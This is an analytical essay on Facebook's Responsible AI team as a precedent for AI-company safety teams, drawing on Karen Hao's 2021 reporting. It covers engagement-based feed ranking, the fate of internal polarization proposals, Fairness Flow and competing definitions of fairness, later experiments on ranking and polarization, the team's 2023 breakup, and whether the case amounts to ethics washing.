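# Facebook's Responsible AI team as a precedent for safety teams at AI companies

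## What the 2021 investigation reported about the Responsible AI team

Facebook's Responsible AI team was a group of researchers and engineers who worked on the social effects of the company's machine-learning systems. It began in April 2018 as the Society and AI Lab (SAIL) and took its later name in 2020, after merging with a group that worked on data privacy. The company, by then called Meta, split the team up in 2023. In *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (2021), Karen Hao, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, reported that the team worked on algorithmic bias, which is when a model systematically treats some groups of people worse or differently, and that it had never been responsible for limiting the harm from showing people whatever they would react to.

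People still discuss the story because AI companies now run safety teams, which try to find and reduce the risks of the company's own models. Those who doubt that such a team can act against its employer's main business cite Facebook's team as one that did not.

### How Facebook ranked posts and tested its models

A ranking model is a machine-learning model that decides which posts, groups or ads a user sees first. Facebook needs such models because each user has more than 1,000 candidate posts a day on average, as Facebook (2021) explained in an engineering post that January. A light model cuts the candidates to about 500. Heavier models then estimate, for each remaining post, the probability that this particular user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on, and the system adds the estimates into one score:

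V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ

Each Y is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. If the weights were 1 for a like, 10 for a comment and 20 for a share, a holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance each of a comment and a share would score 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5. An article that starts quarrels, with chances of 5%, 6% and 3%, would score 0.05 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.25 and rank higher, even though the user is only a quarter as likely to like it. The formula has no term for whether the article is true. The company runs separate checks for harmful content before scoring, and its engineers wrote that they set the weights using surveys about which interactions people found meaningful. Both practices qualify Hao's simpler description of models that maximize engagement.

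Facebook measured engagement, or how much people used the platform, by likes, comments and shares, and by figures such as L6/7, the fraction of people who had logged in on six of the previous seven days. Hao's account of how Facebook tested new models relies on Krishna Gade, who managed engineering for the news feed from 2016 to 2018. Engineers trained a variant of a model, switched it on for a small share of users, and measured the change in engagement. If engagement fell too far, they discarded the variant. Otherwise they released it and kept monitoring it. A model for catching posts that broke the site's rules had to pass the same test as a model for reordering the feed.

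A month later, in Factually's podcast interview *Why Facebook Refuses to Fix the Misinformation Crisis It Created* (2021), Hao explained in more detail how Facebook decided whether a model reduced engagement too much. A drop in engagement did not always rule out a model. Its makers could argue that a large cut in misinformation justified the drop, and people from several parts of the company would then decide. She said they usually decided against it, and the makers went back to look for a model that achieved the same benefit without reducing engagement. Anyone who wanted to give up engagement therefore had the burden of proof, in a company that also tied pay incentives to engagement and growth.

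Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, acknowledged part of the problem. In November 2018 he published a chart showing that engagement rises as a post comes closer to breaking the site's rules. His remedy was to train models to recognize these borderline posts and rank them lower in the feed. Hao thought this was weak because a moderation model needs thousands of examples, often millions, before it can recognize a new kind of falsehood, and the ranking models keep promoting whatever it misses. They disagreed over whether to correct for the effects of the ranking objective or change the objective itself. Facebook's feed still relies on predictions of engagement. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes selecting content "you're most likely to engage with."

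### The polarization task force of 2017 and 2018

Facebook employees had tried to change the objective before. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020), a Wall Street Journal article that Hao drew on, reconstructed the attempt from internal documents and interviews. In a 2016 presentation, company researcher Monica Lee reported extremist content in more than a third of large German political groups on the site, and wrote that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools." Without the same share for other kinds of groups, nobody can tell whether the tools favored extremist groups or accounted for most joins of every kind. But the figure does establish that the company's software was leading people into extremist groups, and that the company had this in writing by 2016.

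Chris Cox, then chief product officer, championed a task force called Common Ground, which worked on polarization through much of 2017 and 2018 alongside new "integrity teams." (Integrity is Facebook's term for work on misinformation, hate speech, polarization and similar problems.) Common Ground's fairly mild ideas included recommending a wider range of groups to people and letting the moderators of a parenting group move a fight about vaccines into a temporary subgroup. Even so, its members warned in mid-2018 that the work might lower engagement, and called some of their proposals "antigrowth."

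Significant changes of this kind needed approval from engineering managers and the policy, legal, marketing and public-relations departments, in a review that employees nicknamed "Eat Your Veggies." Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, played a central part in it. With the proposal known as Sparing Sharing, Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the integrity team for the news feed, wanted to reduce the spread of posts that Facebook's most active accounts disproportionately favored. A user who reacts to 1,500 posts has more influence on an engagement-based system than one who reacts to 15, and the most active accounts were on average far more partisan than the rest. Kaplan worried about the effect on publishers who happened to have enthusiastic followers. Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting and told them to go ahead, but with the weighting cut by 80%. People briefed on the meeting said he also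 asked them not to bring him something like that again.

Facebook did not adopt most of Common Ground's proposals, and the task force disbanded. Kaplan told the Journal that he had wanted "discipline, rigor and responsibility" in the process, and a former marketing director who helped set up the review said it addressed a reasonable fear that engineers would let their politics shape the platform. Rosen (2020) replied for the company in *Investments to Fight Polarization* that the Journal had focused on a couple of rejected initiatives and left out many that went ahead, among them a 2018 change that favored posts from friends and family over news. Both accounts can be true, and Horwitz and Seetharaman also list partial victories. The timing mattered for the Responsible AI team, which was still looking for an agenda while colleagues with a senior sponsor were losing most of their fights over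 ranking.

### From five people to a top priority

In March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users in an attempt to influence their votes. Within weeks Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela to start a team to examine the societal impact of the company's algorithms. Hao called the request "a little vague." Quiñonero Candela, who later joined OpenAI, knew those algorithms well. After joining Facebook in 2012, he had run the team that built models to predict who would click on which ad, then led the group that spread machine learning through the company's products.

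SAIL started with five people and considerable freedom. A former leader in Facebook's AI organization remembered an early proposal to reduce polarization by using software to detect comments that expressed extreme views and hiding them by default, with an option to reveal them. Members also hoped that SAIL would grow into a central office that evaluated AI projects and stopped those that broke its guidelines. At first, though, the team had few resources, and former employees told Hao that it was hard to find support for work that did not help growth.

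Isabel Kloumann, a founding member of the team, had brought with her an early tool for measuring bias in models. She spoke about it, under the name Fairness Flow, at the company's developer conference on May 2, 2018. Quartz's *Facebook says it has a tool to detect bias* reported that the first test was on the algorithm that matches job seekers with employers. Facebook's *AI at F8 2018* (2018) also names the tool among the company's efforts against bias. The work on bias was therefore public more than four months before the central meeting in Hao's account.

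On September 20, 2018, Zuckerberg met Quiñonero Candela for the first time since SAIL's founding. Three weeks earlier, with midterm elections approaching, Trump and other Republican leaders had stepped up their accusation that Facebook, Google and Twitter were suppressing conservatives, and a tweet by Trump had spread the hashtag #StopTheBias. Zuckerberg wanted to hear what the team had learned about AI bias and how to remove it from the models that moderate content. Bias became the team's top priority, and more money and staff followed.

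Hao wrote that Facebook chose to work on bias rather than ranking because it wanted to grow. In her account, work on bias would help Zuckerberg fend off accusations of anti-conservative bias and the resulting threat of regulation by a Republican-led government. It would also prepare the company for laws on algorithmic discrimination, which Schroepfer expected Congress to pass soon. Work on ranking would have reduced engagement. A Facebook spokesperson denied this explanation in the story, telling Hao that the company had created the team "because it was the right thing to do."

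This answer is incomplete, because it explains why the team existed, while Hao was asking why it worked on bias and not on something else. But her own explanation is an inference, as she has acknowledged. She told Factually that Facebook never confirmed that anti-conservative bias came up in the meeting, and that the timing had persuaded her. She says much the same in Hickey's *Karen Hao on Facebook's AI crisis*. In both interviews she placed the meeting about a week after the tweet, but the dates in her story put them 22 days apart, so the two events were further apart than she suggested. Better evidence is that Zuckerberg reportedly asked about content moderation, which Republicans were complaining about, whereas discrimination law bears mainly on ads for housing and jobs.

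Even so, the people who worked on bias had reason to take it seriously. Almost none of Facebook's thousands of models had been checked for bias, and in March 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged the company with discrimination in how it delivered housing ads. Hao had the impression that team members saw a chance to use the same tools, now with leadership's support, against racial and gender bias.

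### What the reporting rests on

In the spring of 2020 Facebook's AI communications director, Ari Entin, asked Hao whether she would like a closer look at the company's AI work, and she chose to write about Quiñonero Candela. Over nine months she interviewed him repeatedly by video with Entin present, and spoke to executives, outside experts, and current and former employees. Many of them asked for anonymity because they had signed nondisclosure agreements or feared retaliation. The company gave her documentation of the team's work but no interview with Zuckerberg. She relied on the Journal for the events of 2016 to 2018, and on the Washington Post and the New York Times for some later interventions by Kaplan's department.

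Hao's finding about the team's mandate, the set of problems it had authority to work on, is the best supported. She wrote that the team never had a mandate to change recommendation systems to limit misinformation, and that no other team had one either. She checked the second claim against a list of integrity initiatives from two company spokespeople. Quiñonero Candela did not dispute the first claim. He told her that ranking was the job of other teams and that his own could not study everything. A company spokesperson objected to the second, saying that the work was spread among the teams with the relevant expertise. Schroepfer had earlier told Hao that the company's best practice for an important and ill-defined problem was to create a dedicated team. By that standard, Facebook had not given misinformation in ranking the treatment it gave bias. However, a list of initiatives cannot show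 that nobody in a product team ever worked on the problem.

Facebook had not advertised the team as doing anything other than fairness work. Facebook's *Day 2 of F8 2019* (2019) presents Quiñonero Candela's work as building fairness into product development so that AI would not discriminate. Hao conceded on the podcast that the company had never really said the team was working on misinformation, and that people had assumed it from the name.

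Some of the most serious claims have less support. A former AI researcher told Hao that "study after study" by his team had confirmed that models which maximize engagement increase polarization, but Hao quoted none of the studies. His team had also proposed to stop optimizing for engagement alone when a user showed signs of depression, but a spokesperson said she could find no documentation of the proposal.

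### Fairness Flow and two meanings of fairness

The team's main product by 2021 was an expanded Fairness Flow, which Kloumann and a colleague described in Facebook's *How we're using Fairness Flow to help build AI* (2021). An engineer supplies a model's predictions, the correct labels, and the group each item belongs to, such as an age group or gender. The tool computes how well the model does on each group, including whether it systematically over- or underpredicts for any group. A second mode compares the judgments of ordinary human labelers with those of experts, to see whether labelers hold different groups to different standards. The tool only detects gaps, so engineers still have to find out why a gap exists and decide whether it is unfair.

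Teams could also choose not to use Fairness Flow. Hao reported that no team working directly on the news feed, ads or other products had to test its models for fairness. In July 2020, Facebook's external civil rights audit had described Fairness Flow as a voluntary pilot, not yet available to all teams, and had urged the company to make such checks mandatory. On March 31, 2021, twenty days after Hao's story, Kloumann and her colleague confirmed that use was "currently optional" and added that the company's goal was to require fairness assessments over time.

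The Responsible AI team and people in Kaplan's department disagreed about how to define fairness, which any test for it requires. In an invented example, groups A and B each post 1,000 items, and 100 of A's posts and 50 of B's are misinformation. A detector that flags only misinformation can catch the same share of it in each group, here 80%, or flag the same number of posts from each.

| | Misinformation posted | Flagged at an equal 80% catch rate | Missed | Flagged if numbers must be equal | Missed |
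|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Group B | 50 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Both | 150 | 120 | 30 | 80 | 70 |

Flagging equal numbers of posts from each group more than doubles the misinformation that gets through. It also gives a false post from group A a 40% chance of being flagged and one from group B an 80% chance, which looks a lot like bias. Raising B's flags to 80 would not help, because B posted only 50 false items and at least 30 of the flags would fall on accurate posts.

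The team's guidelines accepted the first result. In a case study on political ideology, its members wrote that if conservatives post a greater share of misinformation, a fair model will flag a greater share of their content, and likewise for liberals. Members of Kaplan's team reportedly demanded the second result, that a model not affect conservatives more than liberals. A former researcher told Hao that Kaplan's team once blocked a detector of medical misinformation that had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns, and that the change they asked for would have left it with "literally no impact on the actual problem." His description fits a more lopsided case than the one in the table, where the detector still catches 80 items when the numbers are equal. If B had posted only 5 false items, the detector would flag 4 from each group and miss 97 of 105. A spokesperson for Kaplan's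 team denied any pattern of such behavior and declined to comment on the record about retraining misinformation models.

The magazine corrected an earlier version of the story that had wrongly suggested Kaplan used Fairness Flow. According to the corrected version, members of his team invoked fairness to request retraining that contradicted the Responsible AI team's guidelines. Many of these incidents happened before Facebook adopted Fairness Flow, so the tool did not cause them. Hao worried that it could make such incidents routine if engineers adopted the policy team's definition of fairness.

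The equal 80% in the table simplifies what the team recommended. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), the team's own paper, bases removal decisions on how bad each kind of mistake is. It rejects equal removal rates as unworkable for moderation and does not use equal error rates as its baseline either. If missing a bad post is c times as bad as removing a good one, the system should remove any post whose probability of breaking the rules is above 1/(1 + c). If a wrongful removal is ten times worse than a miss, c is 0.1 and the threshold is about 0.91. As long as a mistake is equally bad whichever group it affects, both groups get the same threshold, and their catch rates may then differ. Forcing the error rates to match would usually require more leniency toward the group that breaks the rules more often. The simplification does not affect the point in dispute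 with Kaplan's team, since a group that posts more misinformation should still expect more flags.

Facebook dated the paper by Bakalar and colleagues March 11, 2021, the day Hao's story appeared. The paper bears on her complaint, though neither side seems to have remarked on the connection. Bakalar and colleagues distinguished fairness in implementation, which tools like Fairness Flow measure, from fairness in policy and in the product itself. They wrote that a problem with the product may call for "a fundamental reimagination of a product's goals and objectives," and for product leaders to move significant resources. Whether a news feed should rank by engagement at all is a question about the product's goals, so under the team's own scheme the decision belonged to the people who ran the feed.

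## How far the report holds up: Facebook's reply, later evidence and the team's end

Later evidence bears on three of Hao's claims. Her claim that no team at Facebook had a mandate to change ranking to limit misinformation turned out to be too sweeping. Researchers have since tested her claim that ranking by engagement increases misinformation and polarization, with mixed results. She also thought the Responsible AI team would have failed if it had taken on ranking, and what Meta later did with the team is consistent with that view but doesn't prove it.

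### Who worked on ranking

Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, attacked the story on Twitter within a day. In the tweets that The Next Web (2021) collected, he called it "full of factual errors and incorrect assumptions of ill intent" but did not identify any error about what the team worked on. His most detailed defense concerned Myanmar, where he said Facebook had taken down the government's fake accounts, hired moderators who spoke Burmese, and built a translation system and hate-speech detectors for the language. He admitted that this came too late to prevent some of the harm. These measures were all moderation, whereas Hao's complaint was about ranking.

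LeCun also said that the piece had surprised many of his colleagues. It probably had, because Facebook seems to have expected a story about fairness. Hao said on Twitter that the company had given her an early draft of its fairness paper and timed the paper's release to match her article. VentureBeat read Facebook's March 31 post about Fairness Flow as a reply to her remark that the team's work was "essentially irrelevant" to misinformation and polarization. If the post was a reply, it didn't address her criticism, since even an excellent tool for measuring bias would not reduce either problem.

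Outside experts doubted that Fairness Flow was excellent. Mike Cook, an AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, objected that the tool takes the recorded facts as given. If mostly men click on ads for technology jobs, a model that shows the ads mostly to men could pass its test. Os Keyes of the University of Washington called the tool "a very standard process" and asked whose judgment it counted as correct, given that people in Dubai and Germany might not agree.

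Facebook's better answer, given in the story itself, was that several teams shared the work on ranking and misinformation. Hao countered this with Schroepfer's remark about dedicated teams, but Schroepfer had gone on to say that product teams take on more of the work as an area matures, while "the central team is still needed" to keep up with new methods. By that description, both a central team and people in the product teams should have been working on misinformation in ranking. Six months later, it became clear that a central team had at least been trying to address it.

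The evidence came from Frances Haugen, a former product manager on Facebook's Civic Integrity team, who gave a large collection of internal documents to Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used internal documents to reconstruct what happened after January 2018, when Facebook changed its ranking to favor what it called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Facebook gave a like 1 point, a reshare without text 5 and a significant comment 30, then adjusted for how well the people knew each other. Before that adjustment, four significant comments in a quarrel outweighed a hundred likes. Company researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage, and that misinformation was unusually common among reshared posts.

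Data scientists on the integrity team then proposed changes to ranking. In April 2019 one of them suggested reducing the spread of "deep reshares," which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Others focused on "downstream MSI," a part of the model that raised a post's rank if people further along the chain of reshares seemed likely to share or comment on it. In early tests, weakening that part for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other posts. She told colleagues afterward that he was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to comments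 and shares on political content.

Staff had more freedom in countries where they feared violence. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal Facebook post, describes a month-long test on 4% of users in most of the highest-risk countries, excluding the United States. Staff planned to try three measures: slowing posts that were spreading quickly through reshares, demoting posts at least two reshares from the original, and removing downstream MSI for all content. These measures change how posts spread without judging individual posts, so they work even where the company has few fact-checkers and weak classifiers. Facebook had already begun demoting deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

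These employees therefore had a mandate that covered ranking and misinformation, though they lacked the power to put their changes into the product. Hao was wrong to write that no team had such a mandate, but this doesn't affect her narrower claim that the Responsible AI team never had one.

Proposals also failed for reasons other than engagement. In April 2020, integrity staff asked Zuckerberg to let them demote pages that built an audience by reposting material that had already gone viral. These pages accounted for 64% of the views of misinformation on pages but only 19% of all page views. The staff did not expect the change to reduce logins or likes. After hearing his feedback, they "deprioritized" the plan in favor of work with a "clearer integrity impact," according to TIME's *Facebook Employees Found a Simple Way To Tackle Misinformation*. He did approve several of their other ideas.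 Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that researchers had pursued the idea, found no significant impact at first, and remained free to continue.

Facebook dropped at least one other change for political reasons. In *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin described an internal post from August 2019 about an update that would have favored high-quality news. The post's author wrote that the company had dropped the update to avoid charges of anti-conservative bias. Facebook had earlier denied withholding feed changes because of their effect on any one party, and a spokesperson declined to comment on the discrepancy.

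Facebook did make some changes. When it finally cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active (Nieman Lab, 2021). According to the technology site Input, staff also trained a model to demote the kinds of posts that users had called bad for the world. The model worked, but people opened Facebook less often, so the company adopted a weaker version.

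Nick Clegg, a Facebook vice president, objected that a company can consider many improvements without acting on every researcher's idea (quoted in The Markup). This is reasonable, and documents that a critic of the company chose to copy may overrepresent the refusals. Monika Bickert, the head of global policy management, said, "We do not and we have not prioritized engagement over safety" (Fortune, 2021). Her statement is harder to accept because Stepanov's account of Zuckerberg's condition directly contradicts it, at least for that proposal.

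### What ranking does to the feed

The most direct evidence about Facebook's ranking comes from experiments that outside academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election and began to publish in July 2023. Iyer (2023) summarized the designs in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Researchers randomly assigned consenting American adults to their usual feed or an altered one and invited them to take five surveys. One experiment showed people the newest posts first. Another removed reshared posts; 193,880 people consented, 1.3% of those who saw the invitation. A third experiment, from September 24 to December 23, reduced what people saw from politically like-minded sources by about one-third.

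The newest-first feed cut uncivil content on Facebook by almost half, as a critic of engagement-based ranking would expect. But it also raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds, so Facebook's ranking system as a whole was showing people less from such sources than an unranked feed would have. Removing reshares, however, reduced untrustworthy content, which agrees with the company's internal research. Hao's claim was about models that maximize engagement, but the system the researchers switched off also contained demotions meant to counteract those models, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

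Critics later objected that the system was not in its normal state during the experiment. The dates in *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, an internal Facebook memo from the fall of 2021, support this objection. Facebook had introduced "break glass" measures before and after Election Day, such as limiting the reach of live videos that might concern the election, and it kept some of them until February 2021. The memo described them as blunt instruments that had affected a lot of harmless content. Measures that demote posts matter much more in a ranked feed than in a chronological one, so the experiment probably made Facebook's ordinary ranking look better on misinformation than it was, though it is unclear by how much.

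Ranking can also change what people post. Hagey and Horwitz reported that one Polish party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the 2018 change. That is the party's own estimate, and parties have other reasons to post negative content. But an experiment that changes only a few users' feeds cannot detect such an effect, because those users still see posts written for the old ranking system. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises this objection to the Meta studies. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment, run outside the platforms, in which personalized ranking combined with rewards for engagement led people to consume more extreme content.

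### What ranking does to opinions

None of the three changes to the feed in 2020 had a detectable effect on polarization. The experiment with like-minded sources found no effect on any of the eight attitude measures the researchers had chosen in advance. The researchers suggested that three months might be too short for effects to appear, and that people with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the academics' independence, but he called the studies rigorous.

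An experiment that switches an algorithm off may also miss effects the algorithm had when it was first switched on. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both directions with 4,965 X users for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more engaged, and their views on policy and current events shifted toward conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations. People who moved the other way did not change their views. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. Neither switch changed affective polarization (hostility toward the other party), and X has a different algorithm and owner from Facebook. The study weakens the case for concluding from the 2020 results that ranking has no political effect, but it does not show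 that ranking polarizes people.

Experiments that target hostile content have found small effects. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users and reordered their feeds with a browser extension for a week. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved posts with at least four signs down for some users and up for others. Moving the posts down made users feel 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and moving them up made users feel 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equated each shift with roughly three years of change in such feelings in the United States. They found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew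 no more than moderate ones. A feed that ranks posts by engagement may therefore promote hostility mainly because it promotes political posts in general.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement, but this is weak evidence that there was none. People reshared 0.46% of posts when the extension moved hostile posts down, compared with 0.74% in the control group. The study was too small to show whether this difference was due to chance, which a company that discards models for lowering engagement would want to know.

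Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe a larger test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. They compared the platforms' own ranking with five alternatives. Some moved up posts that showed curiosity or compassion, or that both parties would probably value, and another added news from credible sources. Together, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations, including a 1.5-degree fall in the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties. They had no effect on news knowledge or support for partisan violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences. Time on X rose by about 19 seconds a day, while time on Facebook fell by about 22. Facebook's executives had feared such a loss, but it was tiny and measured only on desktop. Stray and colleagues expect polarization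 to fall further if a platform itself adopted such ranking, because users would start writing posts to suit it.

Both LeCun and the Facebook memo argued that American polarization began to rise before social media and has fallen in other countries where people use Facebook heavily. This is a good argument against calling Facebook the main cause, but it doesn't rule out Hao's claim that ranking makes polarization somewhat worse. There is strong evidence that ranking changes what people see. The evidence for lasting effects on what they think supports small changes on some platforms, and nobody has published an experiment on Facebook that confirms the findings of the "study after study" Hao's source described.

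### How the team ended

Early members of the Responsible AI team had hoped for a central office that could stop AI projects, but Hao did not report that anyone asked for this power and was refused. She based her view that leadership would not have allowed it on how executives had treated other teams. Another example came shortly before she wrote, in December 2020, when Facebook disbanded Civic Integrity, a group of about 300 people who monitored misuse of the site around elections, and folded it into a unit called Central Integrity (Fortune, 2021). BNN Bloomberg quoted an integrity employee's complaint that promising measures were "prematurely stifled or severely constrained," which members of the 2018 task force would have recognized.

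In June 2022, Meta broke up its central AI organization and gave most of the work to product groups, because the central organization had found it hard to integrate its technology deeply into products (Meta, 2022). That is a credible reason for moving the teams that improved recommendations and ads into product engineering. But Responsible AI went to a group called Social Impact, so the change did not place it alongside the engineers responsible for the recommendation and ad models.

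Three months later Meta closed a separate team called Responsible Innovation. Margaret Stewart, a vice president, had set it up in 2018 to help product teams find and address potential harms to society "in all that we build," which was closer to the job Hao had expected Responsible AI to do. It had about two dozen members, including engineers and ethics specialists. Meta said it remained committed to the team's goals and would reassign most of its members, but it did not guarantee all of them jobs. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) linked the closure to a wider effort to cut costs after Meta's first fall in revenue as a public company. Cost-cutting would not explain why Meta chose to close this team in particular.

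The work on bias had changed a product. Meta (2023) described a system for housing ads that regularly compares the age, gender and estimated race of the people who see an ad with those of the audience the advertiser selected. If the two differ widely, the system adjusts delivery to narrow the gap. It receives these details only as totals for groups, not for individuals. This partly meets Cook's 2021 objection, because the system can correct a skewed audience even when the predictions behind it were accurate. Meta built it as part of a settlement with the Justice Department and planned to extend it to ads for jobs and credit. The same update covered prototype "system cards" that explain how an AI system works, buttons that let users ask for more or less of a kind of post, and a tab for recent posts from friends. Users could now avoid some of the ranking, but Meta did not report changing what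 the default feed optimized.

In November 2023 Meta split up the Responsible AI team. Most members joined the generative AI group formed that February, and the rest went to AI infrastructure. The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure* reported that Jon Carvill, a spokesman, said they would continue to support responsible AI across the company and that the changes would "allow us to better scale to meet our future needs." People who work inside a product group have the advantage that they can influence a model early, but they also answer to the managers who want to release it. The split also left no separate team that could have become the office its founders had imagined.

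For years, however, human reviewers in a different part of Meta had to check new features and updates for privacy and other risks and approve them before release. A 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission made the privacy reviews compulsory. In 2025 NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported that the company planned to automate up to 90% of all risk assessments. Human review would no longer be the default. Instead, a product team would fill in a questionnaire, usually receive an instant decision with a list of requirements, and confirm before launch that it had met them.

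Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff the aim was to "simplify decision-making." The company said it was automating only low-risk decisions, auditing the results and leaving novel and complex issues to people. But internal documents showed it was also considering automation for youth risk, AI safety and the spread of falsehoods. Zvika Krieger, director of responsible innovation until 2022, thought reviews could be more efficient, but warned that product managers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how fast they launch products. For users in the European Union, where the law requires stricter policing of platforms, Meta planned to leave decisions and oversight with its headquarters in Ireland.

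## Whether the case was ethics washing

Ethics washing means signaling a commitment to ethics without acting, or intending to act, on it. Hao's story does not use the term, but it appears in the title of a WiDS Worldwide podcast interview with her that discusses the investigation, *Covering AI and Ethics Washing in the Tech Industry*. The term fits the Responsible AI team rather badly, because Facebook mostly advertised the team as working on bias, and the team did work on bias, though with little power. It better fits what one executive said about engagement and safety.

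### What the accusation requires

Ethics washing requires a signal that a company is ethical and something that fails to match that signal, so a company that behaves badly but never advertises its ethics is not ethics washing. On a behavioral account, the mismatch lies in what the company does. On an intention-based account, it lies in why the company sent the signal, for example to improve its reputation or to head off regulation. Mixed accounts use both. Ben Green's introduction to the journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021) gives a mixed definition, in which companies adopt the language of ethics to deflect criticism and regulation without committing to ethical behavior.

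The behavioral account depends on what Facebook told the public about the team and what the team then did, and there is a fair amount of evidence on both. The intention-based account requires evidence of what executives wanted when they publicized the team, such as a memo or testimony from someone involved, and nobody has published any. Hao's disputed account of their motives doesn't provide this evidence, because it mainly explains why they wanted work on bias. If executives told staff to prepare for a discrimination law they expected, they had a selfish reason for requesting real work.

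Hao wrote that Facebook regularly offered its leaders to the media to talk about its reforms. But most companies publicize good work partly for their reputation, and a definition of ethics washing that required only this motive would apply to nearly all of them, so the behavioral account is more useful here.

Hao had used the term before, in MIT Technology Review's *In 2020, let's stop AI ethics-washing and actually do something* (2019). Her "most acute example" was the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which Google announced in March 2019 to advise on hard cases under its AI principles, such as facial recognition. Its members were unpaid outsiders who would meet four times a year and give advice that Google could ignore. According to Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar writing in the same journal issue as Green, 2,556 Google workers signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles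 James, because she opposed LGBT rights. Google dissolved the council after nine days. Hao complained that the council had no veto over questionable projects. Critics could judge it only by its design because it never did any work, whereas Facebook's team had been working for almost three years when Hao's story about it appeared.

### Whether the team had power

An ethics office is merely symbolic if it advertises ethical values but does not change what the organization does. One test comes from strategic contingency theory, an account of power inside organizations from the early 1970s. A unit has power if it copes with uncertainty for the organization, is hard to replace, and is central, each at least to some degree. A unit is central if other units' work is connected to it and the organization's main work would soon suffer without it. A team can meet these conditions for one problem and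 fail them for another, so it makes sense to apply the test separately to bias and to the harms of engagement-driven ranking.

The team did cope with uncertainty about bias. When Zuckerberg took an interest in the subject, Facebook did not know which of its models treated groups differently, and the team could measure the problem and advise on it. Rachad Alao, the team's engineering director, told Hao that leadership had been "very, very pushy" about expanding the work. Facebook was also uncertain about the effects of its ranking, but it was the polarization task force and the integrity teams that studied those. According to Hao, SAIL's own early ideas mostly stayed academic.

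The team was moderately hard to replace for work on bias. Facebook wrote in March 2021 that the team included ethicists, social scientists, data scientists and engineers, a mix that a product group would have struggled to assemble. But Instagram had its own Equity team, which had made the most progress in documenting its models, and at least one outside expert thought Fairness Flow was a standard tool. Facebook did not use the Responsible AI team for work on ranking, so it had nothing to replace there.

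The team's weak point was that it wasn't central to Facebook's product work. Fairness Flow was optional, product teams made the final decision about how to measure fairness, and policy staff could ask for changes that contradicted the team's guidelines. If Facebook had closed the team in early 2021, engineers could have kept releasing models. This was beginning to change by June, when Facebook (2021) published a post about its "five pillars of Responsible AI." The team had written a framework for judging a product's fairness, and the company was starting to build it into the goals of every product team in its AI organization and hoped to eventually require similar goals of all product teams. Facebook did not require the team to review ranking changes for misinformation or polarization.

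The team had a little power over bias and none over engagement harms. Strictly, it was not a symbolic office for bias, because the test requires only some degree of each condition, but it was a symbolic office for engagement harms if Facebook advertised it as dealing with them. A single verdict on the team would hide this difference. The test is also demanding, because an office without power fails it even though such an office can still persuade individual engineers to take more care.

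An ethics office tends to gain power when customers or the public demand it, when governments require its work, or when someone powerful inside the company insists on it, which plausibly explains the difference. Zuckerberg supported the work on bias, and Facebook risked legal trouble over it. Facebook faced public pressure over misinformation too, but no comparable law applied, and the executives who sponsored changes to ranking could not get most of them approved.

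### How much depends on the name

The accusation of ethics washing rests mostly on what Facebook called the team and claimed for it. If Facebook had called the same people the "fairness team" and claimed nothing more for them, little of the accusation would remain, except that the company might have exaggerated how many of its models the team was checking. The feed would have been just as harmful, so clearing Facebook of ethics washing would not answer the complaint of anyone worried about misinformation.

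The team's name, Responsible AI, makes the accusation of ethics washing more plausible. Hao considered fixing the spread of lies "core Responsible AI territory." She showed the team's documentation to Rumman Chowdhury, whose startup advised companies on responsible AI, and Chowdhury found the work "oddly removed from Facebook as a product." Another outside expert, Ellery Roberts Biddle, objected that companies using the phrase can decide what it covers. But the team had merged with a privacy group, which is an ordinary reason for a broad name, and Facebook had described the team's work as being about fairness.

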